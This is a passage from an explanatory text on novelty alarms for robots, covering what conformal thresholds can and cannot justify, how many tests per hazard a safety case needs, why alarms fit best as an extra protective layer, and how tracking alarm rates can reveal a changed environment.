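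A conformal threshold supports only a small part of that claim, the limit on alarms in familiar conditions. To support the rest, engineers must measure the detection rate for each hazard and the stopping distance, including the detector's delay, and show that the fallback works in the new place. Suppose a robot meets an unfamiliar hazard once every 100 hours and would hit half of them. An alarm that stops it in time in 90% of cases reduces collisions from one every 200 hours to one every 2,000. To be 95% confident that the alarm succeeds at least 90% of the time, engineers need 29 independent tests without a miss for each kind of hazard. Mantegazza and colleagues' autoencoder detected camera faults easily but not hanging cables, so an average detection rate across hazards could not support the claim.

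Engineers can't run those tests for hazards nobody has thought of, which are the usual reason for having a novelty alarm. The alarm is therefore easier to defend as an extra layer on top of speed limits, bumpers and obstacle sensors than as the only protection against a danger. Even then, multiplying the layers' failure rates is valid only if the layers fail independently, and an alarm and a planner that both rely on cameras can fail together in the dark.

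Tracking the score over weeks can also provide evidence that a robot's surroundings have changed. If a warehouse robot's alarm rate triples after new lighting is installed, the warehouse may no longer match the conditions assumed in the safety case, and someone should review the safety case before the robot continues at full speed. This use tolerates delays and isolated false alarms that would make the score unsuitable for triggering an emergency stop. A steady alarm rate is weaker evidence that nothing has changed, because worn brakes don't affect the images and a blurred lens can lower the score.
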